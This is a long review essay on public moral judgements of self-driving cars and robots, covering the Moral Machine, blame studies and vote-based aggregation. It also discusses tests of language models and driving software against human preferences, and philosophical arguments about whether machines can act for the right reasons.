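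People who took the pedestrian's position were more willing to have a human driver hit the train than a self-driving car. The model gave a 68% chance that they would want the driver to do so even to save one pedestrian. Perhaps they thought that someone who chooses to drive should bear the danger, whereas the occupant of a self-driving car is only a passenger. These differences appeared only in particular combinations of driver, viewpoint and number of pedestrians, so they are weaker evidence than the overall similarity. Kallioinen and colleagues conclude that people judge cars and drivers largely alike, with a somewhat stronger preference for cars to minimise harm.

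### A robot at the switch

Research on robots seemed at first to show a much clearer difference. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reported two online experiments with 316 people in total. The experiments adapted the trolley problem to a coal mine, where a runaway train will kill four miners unless a repairman, or a repair robot, diverts it onto a side rail where it will kill one. Participants expected the robot, more than the repairman, to sacrifice the one miner. They blamed the repairman more for diverting the train than for doing nothing, but blamed the robot more for doing nothing.

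The difference in blame, which seems to count against giving cars human norms, depended on details of the story. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, Malle and Scheutz report three further studies, the first with 633 people, in which drawings accompanied the text. The difference appeared when the robot looked mechanical but not when it looked like a person. Their laboratory had also found that the difference could disappear if the text emphasised the victim, for example by describing the choice as whether to "direct the train toward the single miner" instead of whether to switch it onto the side rail.

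That may explain a more recent result. In *The Alignment Target Problem*, Chen and Xie (2026) gave the mine story to 1,002 US adults in August 2025. The same share, 71.1%, thought it permissible for the repairman and for the robot to divert the train. Chen and Xie described the choice as directing the train toward the single miner, which is almost word for word the phrasing that had removed the difference before. Their experiment therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier one. But if a phrase can remove the difference, the difference is a weak basis for deciding how a car should behave.

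Kallioinen and colleagues found only small differences in how people judged cars and drivers, even though a car has no face and so might be judged like the mechanical robot. Their participants chose between two outcomes side by side, whereas many of the robot studies told participants what the robot had decided and asked how much blame it deserved. People comparing two outcomes may pay less attention to whether a car or a person is choosing.

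### When people think about the engineers

A robot's behaviour comes from its designers' decisions, which people might judge differently from the robot's conduct. Most such studies leave this out, but it was Chen and Xie's main interest, so they added two versions of the story. In one, participants judged the robot after reading that the company's engineers had programmed it. In the other, they judged the engineers for programming it.

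| Who participants judged | Diverting the train is permissible | Should divert the train |
|---|---|---|
| Repairman | 71.1% | 73.1% |
| Robot | 71.1% | 78.7% |
| Robot, with its programmers mentioned | 61.8% | 68.3% |
| Engineers programming the robot | 62.9% | 65.3% |

Support for the robot diverting the train fell by about ten percentage points when the engineers were mentioned. Chen and Xie interpret this as stricter, more rule-based judgement, and suggest that people expect more of programmers because programmers have time to think. This fits Nyholm and Smids's point that the important decision about a car comes long before the crash.

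That interpretation overstates the result. Around two-thirds of participants still wanted the engineers to program the robot to sacrifice one miner to save four. The difference between the engineers and the repairman was about eight points on each question, which is borderline statistically significant. Participants may also have reacted to the word "company" as much as to the idea of design, since people may suspect a company of protecting its own interests.

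Still, it's a better comparison for a self-driving car than a robot that seems to act on its own is. In the scene with the child, people might forgive a driver for swerving at an uninvolved motorist but object to engineers who planned that swerve for every car in the fleet. The participants in this experiment didn't judge such a case, so this is only a prediction.

People may also decide differently when they program the car themselves. Kallioinen and colleagues describe an experiment by Luzuriaga, Heras and Kunze in which participants either programmed a self-driving car or drove in a simulator. The programmers were more willing than the drivers to endanger the car's occupants to save pedestrians. For an engineer who asks what people would do, the answer therefore depends on whether those people are driving or programming.

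### Who gets the blame

Blame is a separate question from what a driver or car should do, because somebody can do the wrong thing and have a good excuse. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) studied blame in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, using stories in which a car kills a pedestrian while a human and a machine share control. One is the main driver, and the other is supposed to step in if the main driver makes a mistake.

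When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, participants blamed the one at fault. In the first study, the ratings were about 82 for a machine at fault and 86 for a human at fault, compared with about 20 for the driver who made no mistake. But when both failed to avoid the pedestrian, participants blamed the machine less. In the second study, a machine driving alone was rated 75.6 on average. Its rating fell to 59.5 when it had a human as backup, although it had made the same mistake, and to 48.5 when the machine was the backup.

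Participants considered the human and the machine equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain this. Awad and colleagues saw the same pattern after the first fatal crash of a Tesla using Autopilot, in 2016. Neither the system nor the driver braked for a lorry crossing the road, but the press focused on a rumour that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film. Investigators found no evidence for the rumour. Juries might make the same mistake, and Awad and colleagues suggest that national safety laws may be needed because lawsuits would put too little pressure on manufacturers.

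Their third study used dilemmas in which the car would hit either one pedestrian or five. Participants no longer blamed the machine less than the human driver when both made the worse choice. Blame also depended much less on the decision than in the first study. Steering into five people instead of one raised the blame rating by only about 12 points, whereas an unnecessary fatal error in the first study raised it by 63. People seem to blame a driver heavily for an avoidable mistake but much less for choosing badly in a dilemma, so collision dilemmas are probably a poor guide to how the public will react to ordinary crashes.

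A driverless taxi has no human backup to take the blame. *From Trolley to Autonomous Vehicle*, an experiment by Li and colleagues, found that people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when a self-driving car caused a crash than when a human driver did, according to the review in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026). The same review cites work by Zhai and colleagues in which people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because the humans seemed to have less control, but still blamed them to some extent. So people seem to blame the machine only lightly mainly when there is a person beside it to blame.

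People can hold humans and machines to the same norms but blame them differently. In *AI in the Sky*, more than 80% of participants thought that a military drone should launch a missile, whether a human pilot or a machine was deciding. They still blamed the two differently, apparently because they saw the pilot, but not the machine, as part of a chain of command that could justify the decision. According to Chen and Xie's summary of a series of studies by Malle and others, people mostly expect the same of humans and robots when harm is a side effect of saving others, but they sympathise only with the human's predicament.

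Courts make roughly this allowance for decisions made in the "agony of the moment". A company could copy a driver's decision perfectly and still face more blame than the driver would.

### A moral Turing test

These differences might disappear if people knew what was decided but not who or what decided it. Allen and colleagues proposed a Moral Turing Test that relied on hiding the source in this way. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026), in *A moral Turing test*, tried a version of it with language models. Qian works at Google DeepMind.

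They first collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and from two versions of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. Each answer was a yes or no with a written justification. Another 230 people then read a selection of the answers, guessed whether a human or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with it. These readers received a small bonus for every correct guess.

Participants guessed correctly 64% of the time with the older version and 71% with the newer one. Overall, they didn't prefer answers by humans. They agreed more with humans on everyday questions with no moral content, but more with the AI on the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as the bridge version of the trolley problem. Yet in all three types of scenario, they agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, regardless of who wrote them.

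Garcia and colleagues call this an anti-AI bias. It may be one, but the experiment can't establish that believing an answer came from an AI caused participants to disagree with it. Participants guessed the source themselves, and someone who dislikes an answer may decide for that reason that a machine wrote it. There is some sign of this in how participants responded to language about saving lives. They tended to disagree with justifications that used it, and in one set of answers they also took it as a sign of AI, though the models were in fact no more likely than people to sacrifice one person for several. Labelling the answers "human" or "AI" at random would separate the two explanations.

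Other studies suggest that people can accept a moral judgement while distrusting its source. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and Fernandes (2024) had US adults rate moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing that a computer had written any of them. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations as more virtuous, intelligent and trustworthy. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett found that participants considered human advisers more trustworthy but were equally persuaded by language models in everyday dilemmas.

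Current models write far better than GPT-3.5, so the detection rates are mainly of historical interest. A more serious limitation here is that cars don't write justifications. A pedestrian sees only what the car does, and usually knows that nobody is driving. If people's beliefs about who or what made a decision do affect whether they agree with it, making the car's decisions more human-like won't avoid the effect, because people can still tell that the car is driving itself.

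### Which norms carry over

People largely apply the same norms to self-driving cars as to human drivers when judging which outcome to choose. Most want both to save the greater number, and the differences in traffic experiments are small. There are exceptions outside traffic. Chen and Xie cite a 2025 study by Kneer and Viehoff in which people more often wanted an AI than a human to put fairness before total benefit when distributing scarce resources. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on rescues after accidents. People judged a robot more favourably for saving one innocent victim than for saving two people who had caused the accident. If people judged cars the same way, at least those willing to blame a child for running out would favour saving the oncoming driver in the scene with the child.

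People may agree with an outcome and still not want a machine to choose it. In *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, Bigman and Gray report nine studies in which people objected to machines making moral decisions, including decisions about driving, partly because they thought machines lacked a complete mind. Copying human judgement more closely wouldn't remove that objection unless it also persuaded people that the car had a mind.

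The argument from acceptance is more convincing for everyday driving. In December 2025, a power cut put out traffic signals across a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treated the dark junctions as four-way stops, but sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before proceeding. The requests piled up, and cars sat with hazard lights flashing while human drivers honked and drove around them. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, notes that none of the Waymos crashed, and complains that the episode made the news when the roughly 115 Americans who die on the roads on an average day did not. He blames a double standard, but the drivers were honking because the cars weren't driving as they expected.

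People can be annoyed by a car's hesitation at a junction because they can see it, but how the car would weigh a passenger's safety against a pedestrian's is hidden from them. Passengers ride in Waymo's cars every day, presumably without knowing how the cars would make that choice.

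## Can a record of what people judge tell a car what it should do?

Suppose researchers found that nearly everybody agreed on how a car should weigh a passenger's safety against a pedestrian's. That would show what people think, but it wouldn't follow that the car should drive that way, because nearly everybody can be wrong. Furey and Hill (2020) discuss this objection to moral surveys in *MIT's moral machine project is a psychological roadblock to self-driving cars*, with the extreme example of a population that overwhelmingly supports slavery, which wouldn't make slavery ethical.

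Philosophers call this the is-ought gap. They usually trace it to David Hume, who complained in the eighteenth century that writers on morality moved from "is" to "ought" without explaining how. An engineer who wants to base a car's code on a survey needs an extra premise that connects what people judge to what the car should do. At least three premises could make that connection, and each requires something different from the survey.

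One argument for using people's judgments is democratic legitimacy. Everybody on the road has to live with the car's rules, so they are entitled to decide them by a fair procedure. The result has authority even if a better rule exists, as with speed limits. A survey has that authority only if it resembles a proper vote, in which the right people take part and know what they are deciding.

Another is that people's judgements are evidence of what is right, much as witnesses' reports are evidence of what happened. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet showed that a majority can be far more reliable than the individuals in it. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, but this falls to about 2% if each person is right only 40% of the time. Pooling judgements removes the mistakes that differ from person to person and amplifies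 the ones that people share.

*Of trolleys and self-driving cars* (Königs, 2022) quotes the philosopher John Rawls's description of a third approach, reflective equilibrium. People have moral convictions at every level, from particular cases to abstract principles, and each starts with some credibility. People revise the convictions that conflict until the whole set fits together. Survey answers would be inputs to this process, and people might end up rejecting some of them.

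### The Moral Machine

The largest collection of such answers comes from the Moral Machine, a website that opened in June 2016. Visitors saw two pictures of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed, one in which it stayed on course and one in which it swerved. Each outcome killed a different group of one to five characters. Visitors clicked on a picture to answer the question "What should the self-driving car do?" *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

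Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 tested six factors twice each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, higher or lower social status, fit or less fit, and women or men. Three more factors varied at random in every dilemma: which group would die if the car stayed on course, whether a group was in the car or on the crossing, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. There were about 26 million possible combinations.

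Awad and colleagues calculated an average effect for each of the nine factors. They treated the two groups in a dilemma as separate records and marked each one as spared or not. For age, the calculation was essentially:

effect of age = share of younger groups spared − share of older groups spared

The other factors varied at random, so their influence tends to cancel out. Awad and colleagues reweighted the answers to correct for the website showing some combinations more often than others.

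The effect of age was 0.49. Each dilemma about age set a younger group against an older one, and exactly one group survived, so the two shares add up to 1 and respondents spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time. The preference for staying on course was only 0.06, or about 53% to 47%.

Respondents most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people who were crossing legally and people of higher status. They had weaker preferences for sparing fit people, women and pedestrians. Nearly half a million also gave details such as their age, income, politics and religion. These traits affected the strength of some preferences but didn't reverse any.

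The size of an effect depends partly on which dilemmas the researchers chose to show. Awad and colleagues expected that giving equal weight to dilemmas between similar groups, such as young people against young people, would halve the effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species. An engineer therefore can't copy 0.49 into a cost function as the moral weight of youth.

### Three groups of countries

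Awad and colleagues compared the 130 countries that had at least 100 respondents. They described each country by its nine effects and used a clustering algorithm to group the countries with the most similar profiles. The "Western" cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The "Eastern" cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the "Southern" cluster consists of Latin America, France and some territories with French influence.

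The preferences for sparing the young and for sparing people of higher status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. Southern countries also had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women. People in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of pedestrians who crossed illegally.

A defender of democratic legitimacy can accept these differences, since countries already have different traffic laws. They are a bigger problem for anyone who treats the answers as evidence of moral truth. The preference for sparing people of higher status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality. Awad and colleagues consider the possibility that people who live with inequality absorb it into their moral preferences. This is easier to believe than the idea that an executive's life becomes more valuable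 than a homeless person's as a country's incomes diverge. If inequality skews many people's answers in the same direction, a larger sample wouldn't correct the error.

### Turning the answers into a vote

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) used answers collected by the Moral Machine to build software that chooses between outcomes. Three of the seven authors also worked on the Moral Machine experiment. Because ethicists haven't agreed on principles to program, the researchers propose that software should learn a model of each person's preferences and let the models vote. The vote is a last resort for dilemmas that the car has no technical way to avoid and the law doesn't settle.

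The system works in four steps. It starts with data, in this case about 18.3 million comparisons by 1.3 million people. It then describes each outcome with 23 numbers, such as how many girls or elderly men would be affected and whether they were crossing legally, and fits 23 weights to each voter's answers. An outcome's score is the sum of its numbers multiplied by the voter's weights, and the model predicts:

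chance that the voter prefers A to B = Φ(score of A − score of B)

Φ is a function based on the bell curve. It gives 50% when the scores are equal and 84% when A's score is higher by 1, so it works much like the logistic function in the value-of-life model.

In the third step, the system averages the weights over all voters, because a car has no time to run 1.3 million models during an emergency. In the fourth, the car uses the average weights to score the available outcomes and picks the one with the highest score. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that, given this averaged model, the chosen outcome would be a winner under many common voting rules. The car therefore doesn't have to simulate a vote, and designers don't have to choose among those rules.

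The car ends up using a weighted sum, which is like an ordinary cost function except that the car chooses the option with the highest score. Averaging voters' weights can also give a different result from counting their votes. Suppose two voters give a feature a weight of 1 and a third gives it −3. The first two would each choose an outcome with that feature 84% of the time and the third almost never, so average support is 56%. But the average weight is −0.33, so the car would reject the outcome that most of the votes favour.

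Such reversals seem to be rare. In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model picked the same winner as a fuller vote among the individual models 98.2% of the time with two possible outcomes, and 95.1% with ten. The test only compares models of voters with each other, so it doesn't show that the system matches the voters themselves, let alone that its choices are right.

The individual models are also rough, because voters made about 14 comparisons each on average, too few to determine 23 weights. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge this, and that some visitors may have been poorly informed or answered carelessly, but they expect much of the noise to cancel out. They cite a suggestion by Conitzer and colleagues that pooling could produce a system morally better than any individual, because personal mistakes would cancel out. By Condorcet's reasoning, pooling may remove personal mistakes,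 but it would not remove a bias that most voters share.

The system also has problems as a democratic procedure. If 60% of voters give a factor a weight of 1 and 40% give it −1, the average is 0.2, and the minority loses every dilemma that depends on that factor, in every car. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, 2023) raises this kind of worry. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the theory to more voting rules but leaves open how to stop people from misreporting their preferences or voting several times. Visitors to a website in 2016 had little reason to do either, but a carmaker would have plenty of reason if the votes determined how much its cars had to protect pedestrians.

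### Who answered, and what they could say

The respondents chose to visit the website, so they don't represent their countries. Awad and colleagues reply that recruiting representative samples in hundreds of countries would have been nearly impossible, and that their clusters match known cultural groupings, which suggests the data are reliable. They add that their sample probably resembles the people who will use self-driving cars first, but this doesn't help with legitimacy, since a pedestrian with no interest in technology has as much at stake as an early passenger.

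Furey and Hill object that people judge such cases differently depending on the order in which they see them, and that the website didn't control for this. But Awad and colleagues varied the order between sessions, so order effects should largely average out. Furey and Hill's complaint that the characters are ambiguous is harder to dismiss. Some of their relatives took a character with a medical symbol for a doctor and others for a patient, and made different choices as a result.

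Furey and Hill also argue that the dilemmas leave out cases in which saving the most lives seems wrong. For example, a car that must hit one of two vehicles would do less harm by hitting the one whose passenger is wearing a seat belt, but this would punish people for being careful. The criticism is fair, but they go too far when they say that the project elicits only utilitarian intuitions, because the preference for sparing people who cross legally isn't about the number of lives.

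The Moral Machine presented every outcome and every character's identity as certain. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic but necessary to keep the project manageable. The data therefore don't cover the scene with the child in the road, where the swerve has an 85% chance of causing no crash between the cars. The closest dilemma with certain outcomes would set one child's death against the deaths of two adults. The website didn't include even that dilemma, because it never set a car's passengers against people in another vehicle.

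### When people can ask for equal treatment

Visitors also had no way to say that a car should ignore age or gender. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested whether this mattered with samples from the United States and Britain. One group of 1,129 people had to choose between programming cars to save men or women, and 87.7% chose women. Another 1,223 people could also choose to treat men and women equally, and 97.9% did. About 80% chose to treat people of different ages equally.

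Bigman and Gray illustrate the danger by imagining that the Moral Machine had asked people to choose between black and white victims. The answers might well have shown a racial bias, but nobody would conclude that the public wanted racist cars.

Awad and colleagues replied that visitors who thought age irrelevant could have ignored it and decided by something else, such as always staying on course. If millions had done so, the effect of age would have been close to zero. They also objected that the first two options mentioned killing one group to save another, while the third mentioned only treating lives equally. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people "indiscriminately". When Bigman and Gray used more neutral wording in a second study, support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Support was still 92.6% for gender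 and 84.7% for status.

The reply also presented new data from a page that visitors could open after finishing their dilemmas. It had one slider for each of the nine factors, and 585,531 visitors moved at least one of them. The midpoint of each slider meant equal treatment. For age, the midpoint wasn't the most common choice, and the preference for the young remained strong. The midpoint was the most common choice for gender, fitness and status, although the same visitors had tended to spare higher-status characters in the dilemmas.

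The sliders are good evidence that people don't endorse every preference their choices reveal, but weaker evidence about age. Visitors had just chosen whom to kill in 13 dilemmas, and each slider started at an estimate of their preference based on those choices. Both may have influenced where they left the sliders. People seem to want cars to ignore status and gender, but what they want cars to do about age seems to depend on how researchers ask.

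The German commission's rules forbid distinctions by age, and they forbid people who create traffic risks from sacrificing those who don't. Bergmann, Schlicht and colleagues (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicles Require Socio-Political Acceptance*, found that people depart from both rules in simulated driving dilemmas. Participants took the victims' ages into account and were willing to swerve onto a pavement if this saved more lives. They were also surprisingly willing to sacrifice themselves.

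This need not trouble the commission's defenders. Constitutions protect some rights from majorities because majorities sometimes want to violate them. Awad and colleagues agree that governments need not follow public opinion on age, but they warn of a strong backlash when a car sacrifices children. That risk doesn't make the rule wrong, though it is a reason to explain the rule carefully and perhaps to expect trouble.

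Awad and colleagues seem ambivalent about how their data should be used. In the supplement to their paper, they write that they don't endorse valuing some people above others. Yet they end the paper by looking forward to machines that "unerringly follow these moral preferences", once a community has decided what it believes to be right.

### Königs's case against judging by cases

Peter Königs gives a reason for doubt that would apply even to a perfect survey. Most people accept diverting the trolley but not pushing the man off the bridge. At first sight, the two cases don't differ in any way that matters morally. If they don't, the same answer should apply to both, so at least one of these judgments must be wrong.

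Philosophers have mostly kept both judgements and looked for a difference between the cases that would justify them. The principle they need must match people's reactions and also seem right in itself. A principle about the victims' hair colour would not seem right, even if it matched people's reactions perfectly. Königs calls this approach the optimistic solution, and thinks such a principle would probably apply to self-driving cars too. But more than 40 years of work have produced no principle that most philosophers accept, and some results make success look unlikely. Greene found that most people reject pushing the man onto the track but accept using a switch to drop him through a trapdoor. It is hard to see why a trapdoor should make killing him permissible.

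Königs therefore favours the pessimistic solution that people's reactions to trolley cases follow factors that don't matter morally. Because collision dilemmas closely resemble trolley cases, he thinks we should also distrust reactions to them and rely instead on more general judgements, such as that killing is worse than injuring. On this view, the Moral Machine's results probably have no bearing on what cars should do.

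Königs considers two objections. The first is that trolley cases may mislead people because they are so simplified, and that realistic traffic cases might produce better reactions. He replies that realism would add risk and uncertainty, which people are notoriously bad at handling. The second is that general judgements may only be summaries of reactions to many cases, and so share the faults of those reactions. He replies that trolleys and car crashes would make up a tiny fraction of those cases.

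Experiments about cars support him more directly than the trolley problem does. In one study by Frank and colleagues, people's choices depended heavily on which seat the passenger was in, though no plausible principle makes the seat matter when nobody is driving.

Nobody has found the principle, but the conclusion that there probably isn't a good one is less secure. Fluent speakers can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical long before linguists can state the rule it breaks. Königs allows that there may be a messy principle nobody has thought of yet, but he thinks this is unlikely. The trapdoor result makes his view reasonable, though we can't tell from it which reactions are bad.

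General judgements also have problems. Bigman and Gray asked people about general policies, and changing the wording still shifted some answers by more than 16 points. One of Königs's own examples of a plausible general judgement is that killing someone who has broken traffic rules is more permissible than killing someone who hasn't. By that judgement, it would be more permissible to kill the seven-year-old who ran into the road than someone who had broken no rules. Most people would want to add an exception for children because of their reaction to a particular case.

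Each of the Moral Machine's averages also summarises how a general factor affected choices across many dilemmas, not just reactions to a single case. Several agree with Königs's list, which puts humans before animals, more lives before fewer, and law-abiding people before rule-breakers. These priorities were plausible without the survey, so it adds little support for them. It adds most on age, where ethicists disagree, but its results on age are the least dependable.

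So Königs gives a good reason not to let reactions to cases settle the matter, but no good reason to ignore them altogether. Reflective equilibrium can take them into account without treating them as decisive, and he accepts that a sophisticated version might discount unreliable intuitions. In the scene, somebody might start out convinced that the car should swerve to protect the child and also that cars must not value people differently by age, two judgements that seem to conflict. On reflection, they might decide that braking troubles them because it leaves one person with a risk of 0.30 when swerving would leave nobody above 0.12. They could then keep the judgement about the child and base it on a principle that applies equally to adults. Somebody else might give up the judgement about the child instead, because the oncoming driver did nothing to create the danger. Both have to give reasons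 under this method, but they won't necessarily agree.

### Scoring language models against the average

The same problem has returned in research on large language models, which some developers want to use in cars. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, gave up to 10,000 Moral Machine dilemmas to each of 75 model configurations, calculated the nine effects for each, and measured how far they were from the human ones:

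distance = √(sum over the nine factors of (model's effect − human effect)²)

Larger models tended to be closer to the human averages. The distance was about 21% smaller for models with ten times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and size alone explained about half of the variation in distance. Models that reasoned at length before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller ones.

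Takemoto describes this as an improvement in moral judgement and recommends larger or reasoning models where ethical failures would have serious consequences. But he acknowledges that the human averages come mostly from Western participants and aren't a universal moral standard. This limitation undermines his recommendation, because a model with a distance of zero would reproduce the average choices of the website's visitors, including their preference for executives over homeless people, which many of them rejected when they could answer with a slider.

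A model can score worse for following the law. Suppose a model matched the human averages on eight factors but ignored age, as German law requires of a driverless car. Its distance would be 0.49. If it instead favoured the young twice as strongly as people do, its distance would be the same, because the formula ignores the direction of the difference. A low distance shows that a model can predict a certain population's answers. This is useful for research on public opinion, but a developer would need a separate argument to treat it as a sign of ethical reliability.

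### Moral tests for driving software

*Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tests what a simulated car does instead of what a language model answers. It uses metamorphic testing, a method for checking software when nobody knows the right output. Testers change one thing about the input and check whether the output changes, or stays the same, as it should.

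Tang and colleagues drew four such requirements from the Moral Machine, the German commission's rules and theories of human values:

- The car should follow the same path if only a person's age, gender or similar characteristic changes.
- It should be less likely to hit a human than an animal.
- When there are fewer people in one lane than in the other, it should cause no more casualties than the number in the emptier lane.
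- It should be more likely to hit a pedestrian who is breaking traffic rules than one who is obeying them.

They tried the method on the driving software built into a commercial simulator, starting the car too fast to stop, for example at 100 km/h. In one test, with a woman straight ahead and a girl in the left lane, the car tended to hit the girl. In another, it hit a pedestrian instead of a boar.

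We may learn little from these results about how the software values people. A program that steered left around any obstacle would also hit the girl, without distinguishing her from an adult. Testers could check for this by swapping the two pedestrians. If the car then hit the woman, it would be steering by position, not age. A good result can also mislead, because software that couldn't detect pedestrians would follow the same path whoever was there and so pass the test of equal treatment.

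Survey findings alone didn't determine the list of requirements. Somebody had to rely on something else to choose which public preferences to keep. The list omits the public's strong preference for sparing the young, because the German rules forbid it, but includes a test based on the preference for sparing law-abiding pedestrians. To support that test, Tang and colleagues cite a survey in which 86% of respondents chose to hit a young girl crossing on red to spare an elderly woman crossing on green. If engineers applied the same principle to the child in the road, a car that protected the child by endangering the oncoming driver would fail.

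The equal-treatment test has a more practical use in ordinary driving. Tang and colleagues cite research in which perception systems failed to detect children about 20% more often than adults. Testers can look for this fault without knowing whom the public would prefer a car to hit. They can replace an adult on a crossing with a child and check whether the car still brakes in time.

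## What is missing when a machine runs a human model

A car could pass all these tests and still differ from a person making the same choice. It has no motives, feels no guilt and can't be persuaded by a friend. Some of these differences change what the car does, while others change who is responsible for it, or only how we describe it.

### Acting for the right reasons

In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. They were writing about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human operator, but they realised the argument might also count against driverless cars.

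Dombrovszki (2021), in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, traces the argument to just war theory, which requires a state to have a just cause for going to war and to act because of that cause, rather than use it as a pretext. Purves and his colleagues extend this requirement to individual soldiers, so that anyone who decides matters of life and death must act for the right reasons. They claim that acting for a reason takes an attitude such as a belief or a desire, which a machine that runs on algorithms can't have, so they conclude that it can't meet the requirement even if it makes every decision correctly.

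Their example is a sociopathic soldier who follows orders and kills only people the rules of war allow him to kill, but never sees their suffering as a reason against killing them. They argue that anyone who objects to sending him to war should also object to sending the machine. They consider this objection serious but think large enough benefits could outweigh it.

A self-driving car that brakes for a child doesn't care about the child either. Purves and his colleagues give two reasons for treating cars differently from weapons. People build cars for peaceful purposes, and cars rarely make lethal decisions, whereas weapons make them all the time. Dombrovszki replies that a just war also aims to protect innocent people. He adds that enemy soldiers are legitimate targets, so only mistaken killings should count in the comparison, and that nobody has said how many lethal decisions would be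 too many.

Another weakness of the point about frequency is that it applies only to collision dilemmas, which are rare. A planner distributes small risks of death on every trip, and if those choices count as decisions about life and death, cars make them constantly.

Other critics reject the argument itself. Arandjelović's *A Case for 'Killer Robots'* discusses several replies that Burri made in 2018. One is that the sociopathic soldier is a poor comparison, because only his superiors' orders keep him from doing wrong, while the argument imagines a machine that always acts permissibly. Burri also accepts that someone capable of having proper reasons may show disrespect by killing without them, but he denies that this applies to something incapable of having such reasons.

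Arandjelović goes further and argues that machines can have reasons. He defines a reason as a representation of knowledge that moves an agent to act, whether it is stored in a brain or in an artificial neural network. He adds that human soldiers seldom kill for the right reasons. His definition seems too broad, since a thermostat's temperature reading would qualify, but the comparison with people is fair. A driver who brakes within 1.4 seconds has hardly had time to consider the value of a child's life, and we don't think less of the braking for that.

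Designers' reasons can affect how a self-driving car drives. Suppose one company includes a risk term in its cost function because it cares about pedestrians, and another does so because it fears lawsuits. If the formulas are identical, the cars will take identical paths. But cyclists rarely sue over a close pass, so the second company has little reason to add a term for frightening them, and its cars may well pass closer to them.

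In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) argues that a moral dilemma always belongs to a particular person. In his example, Adam has to decide whether doctors should keep trying to save his father, who is in a coma and whose organs could save three other people. Adam asks an app trained on ethicists' opinions, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly. Sparrow thinks this is a caricature of moral reasoning, although he sees nothing wrong with using an app to calculate mortgage payments. If the choice later seems wrong, any remorse will be about Adam's decision, not about how the app reached its suggestion.

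On this view, the people who chose the car's weights, rather than the car itself, face the dilemma in the scene with the child, and they can't pass it on to the software. This affects who is responsible for the choice, but not which path the car takes.

### Motivation and emotion

People in Rest's model may fail to act on their judgements, but a planner always carries out the option that scores best. This is a clear advantage over human drivers, who may retaliate when somebody cuts in front of them or lose patience by the end of a shift.

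The same feature is dangerous when the formula is wrong. Under the egalitarian rule that de Moura and colleagues tested, the software selected an action that hit two pedestrians, although another action would have spared one of them and been better for everybody. Most people would be horrified by that choice before they could say what was wrong with the formula, but the software had nothing outside the score that could stop it.

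Engineers can substitute checks for emotion, such as one that rejects any path when another is better for every road user. But they have to think of each check beforehand, while people can feel horror in cases that nobody anticipated. People can also feel horror for bad reasons, because their quick reactions include prejudices. Replacing emotion with checks therefore improves the car's choices in some cases and worsens them in others.

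Rhim and colleagues cite research in which moral emotions were an important part of how ordinary drivers judged crash dilemmas. An engineer could try to represent these emotions by adding a "guilt" term to the cost function, but it would be just another cost. Guilt may also lead a person who has injured a cyclist to drive more carefully for years without being told to, whereas a planner's weights stay the same after a crash until somebody changes them.

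*A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI* (Jenkins and Purves, 2016) points out that robots may lack empathy and other capacities that people need for moral decisions. A robust artificial intelligence might have those capacities, but it might also have moral standing, and creating it to do our bidding would then be a moral problem too. This dilemma is less pressing for ordinary driving, where a risk term can make a car slow down outside a school, as empathy may lead a human driver to do.

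### Correction by other people

In Haidt's model, people change their moral judgements mostly through other people. If a driver passes a cyclist too closely, the cyclist may complain at the next red light, or a passenger may object. Complaining to a driverless taxi has no effect unless the company records the complaint and someone there acts on it.

The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots able to tell friend from foe will sometimes get it wrong, so they should be able to interpret people's expressions of blame and respond properly. A self-driving car could treat a honk as an expression of blame, but honks are hard to interpret. During the San Francisco power cut, drivers honked at Waymos that had stopped out of caution. A car that learned from every honk might drive the way the most impatient people want.

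Companies correct their cars by updating the software, and they can do this without agreeing on who is to blame for a crash. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* compares the fatal Tesla Autopilot crash of 2016 with one that year in which a Google car hit a bus. Google accepted partial responsibility, while Tesla emphasised that its customers had to take control and responsibility. Both companies promised updates to help their cars handle similar situations.

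An update changes every car in a fleet at once. One human driver in a hundred might misread a certain kind of junction, but if the fleet's software misreads it, every car gets it wrong until the company fixes the fault.

Rhim and colleagues warn that it would be difficult to change self-driving cars' decisions once the cars are part of daily life. A company can send out new software overnight, but people adapt to how cars behave. Pedestrians who have learned that driverless cars always stop for them would be in danger if an update made the cars less likely to stop.

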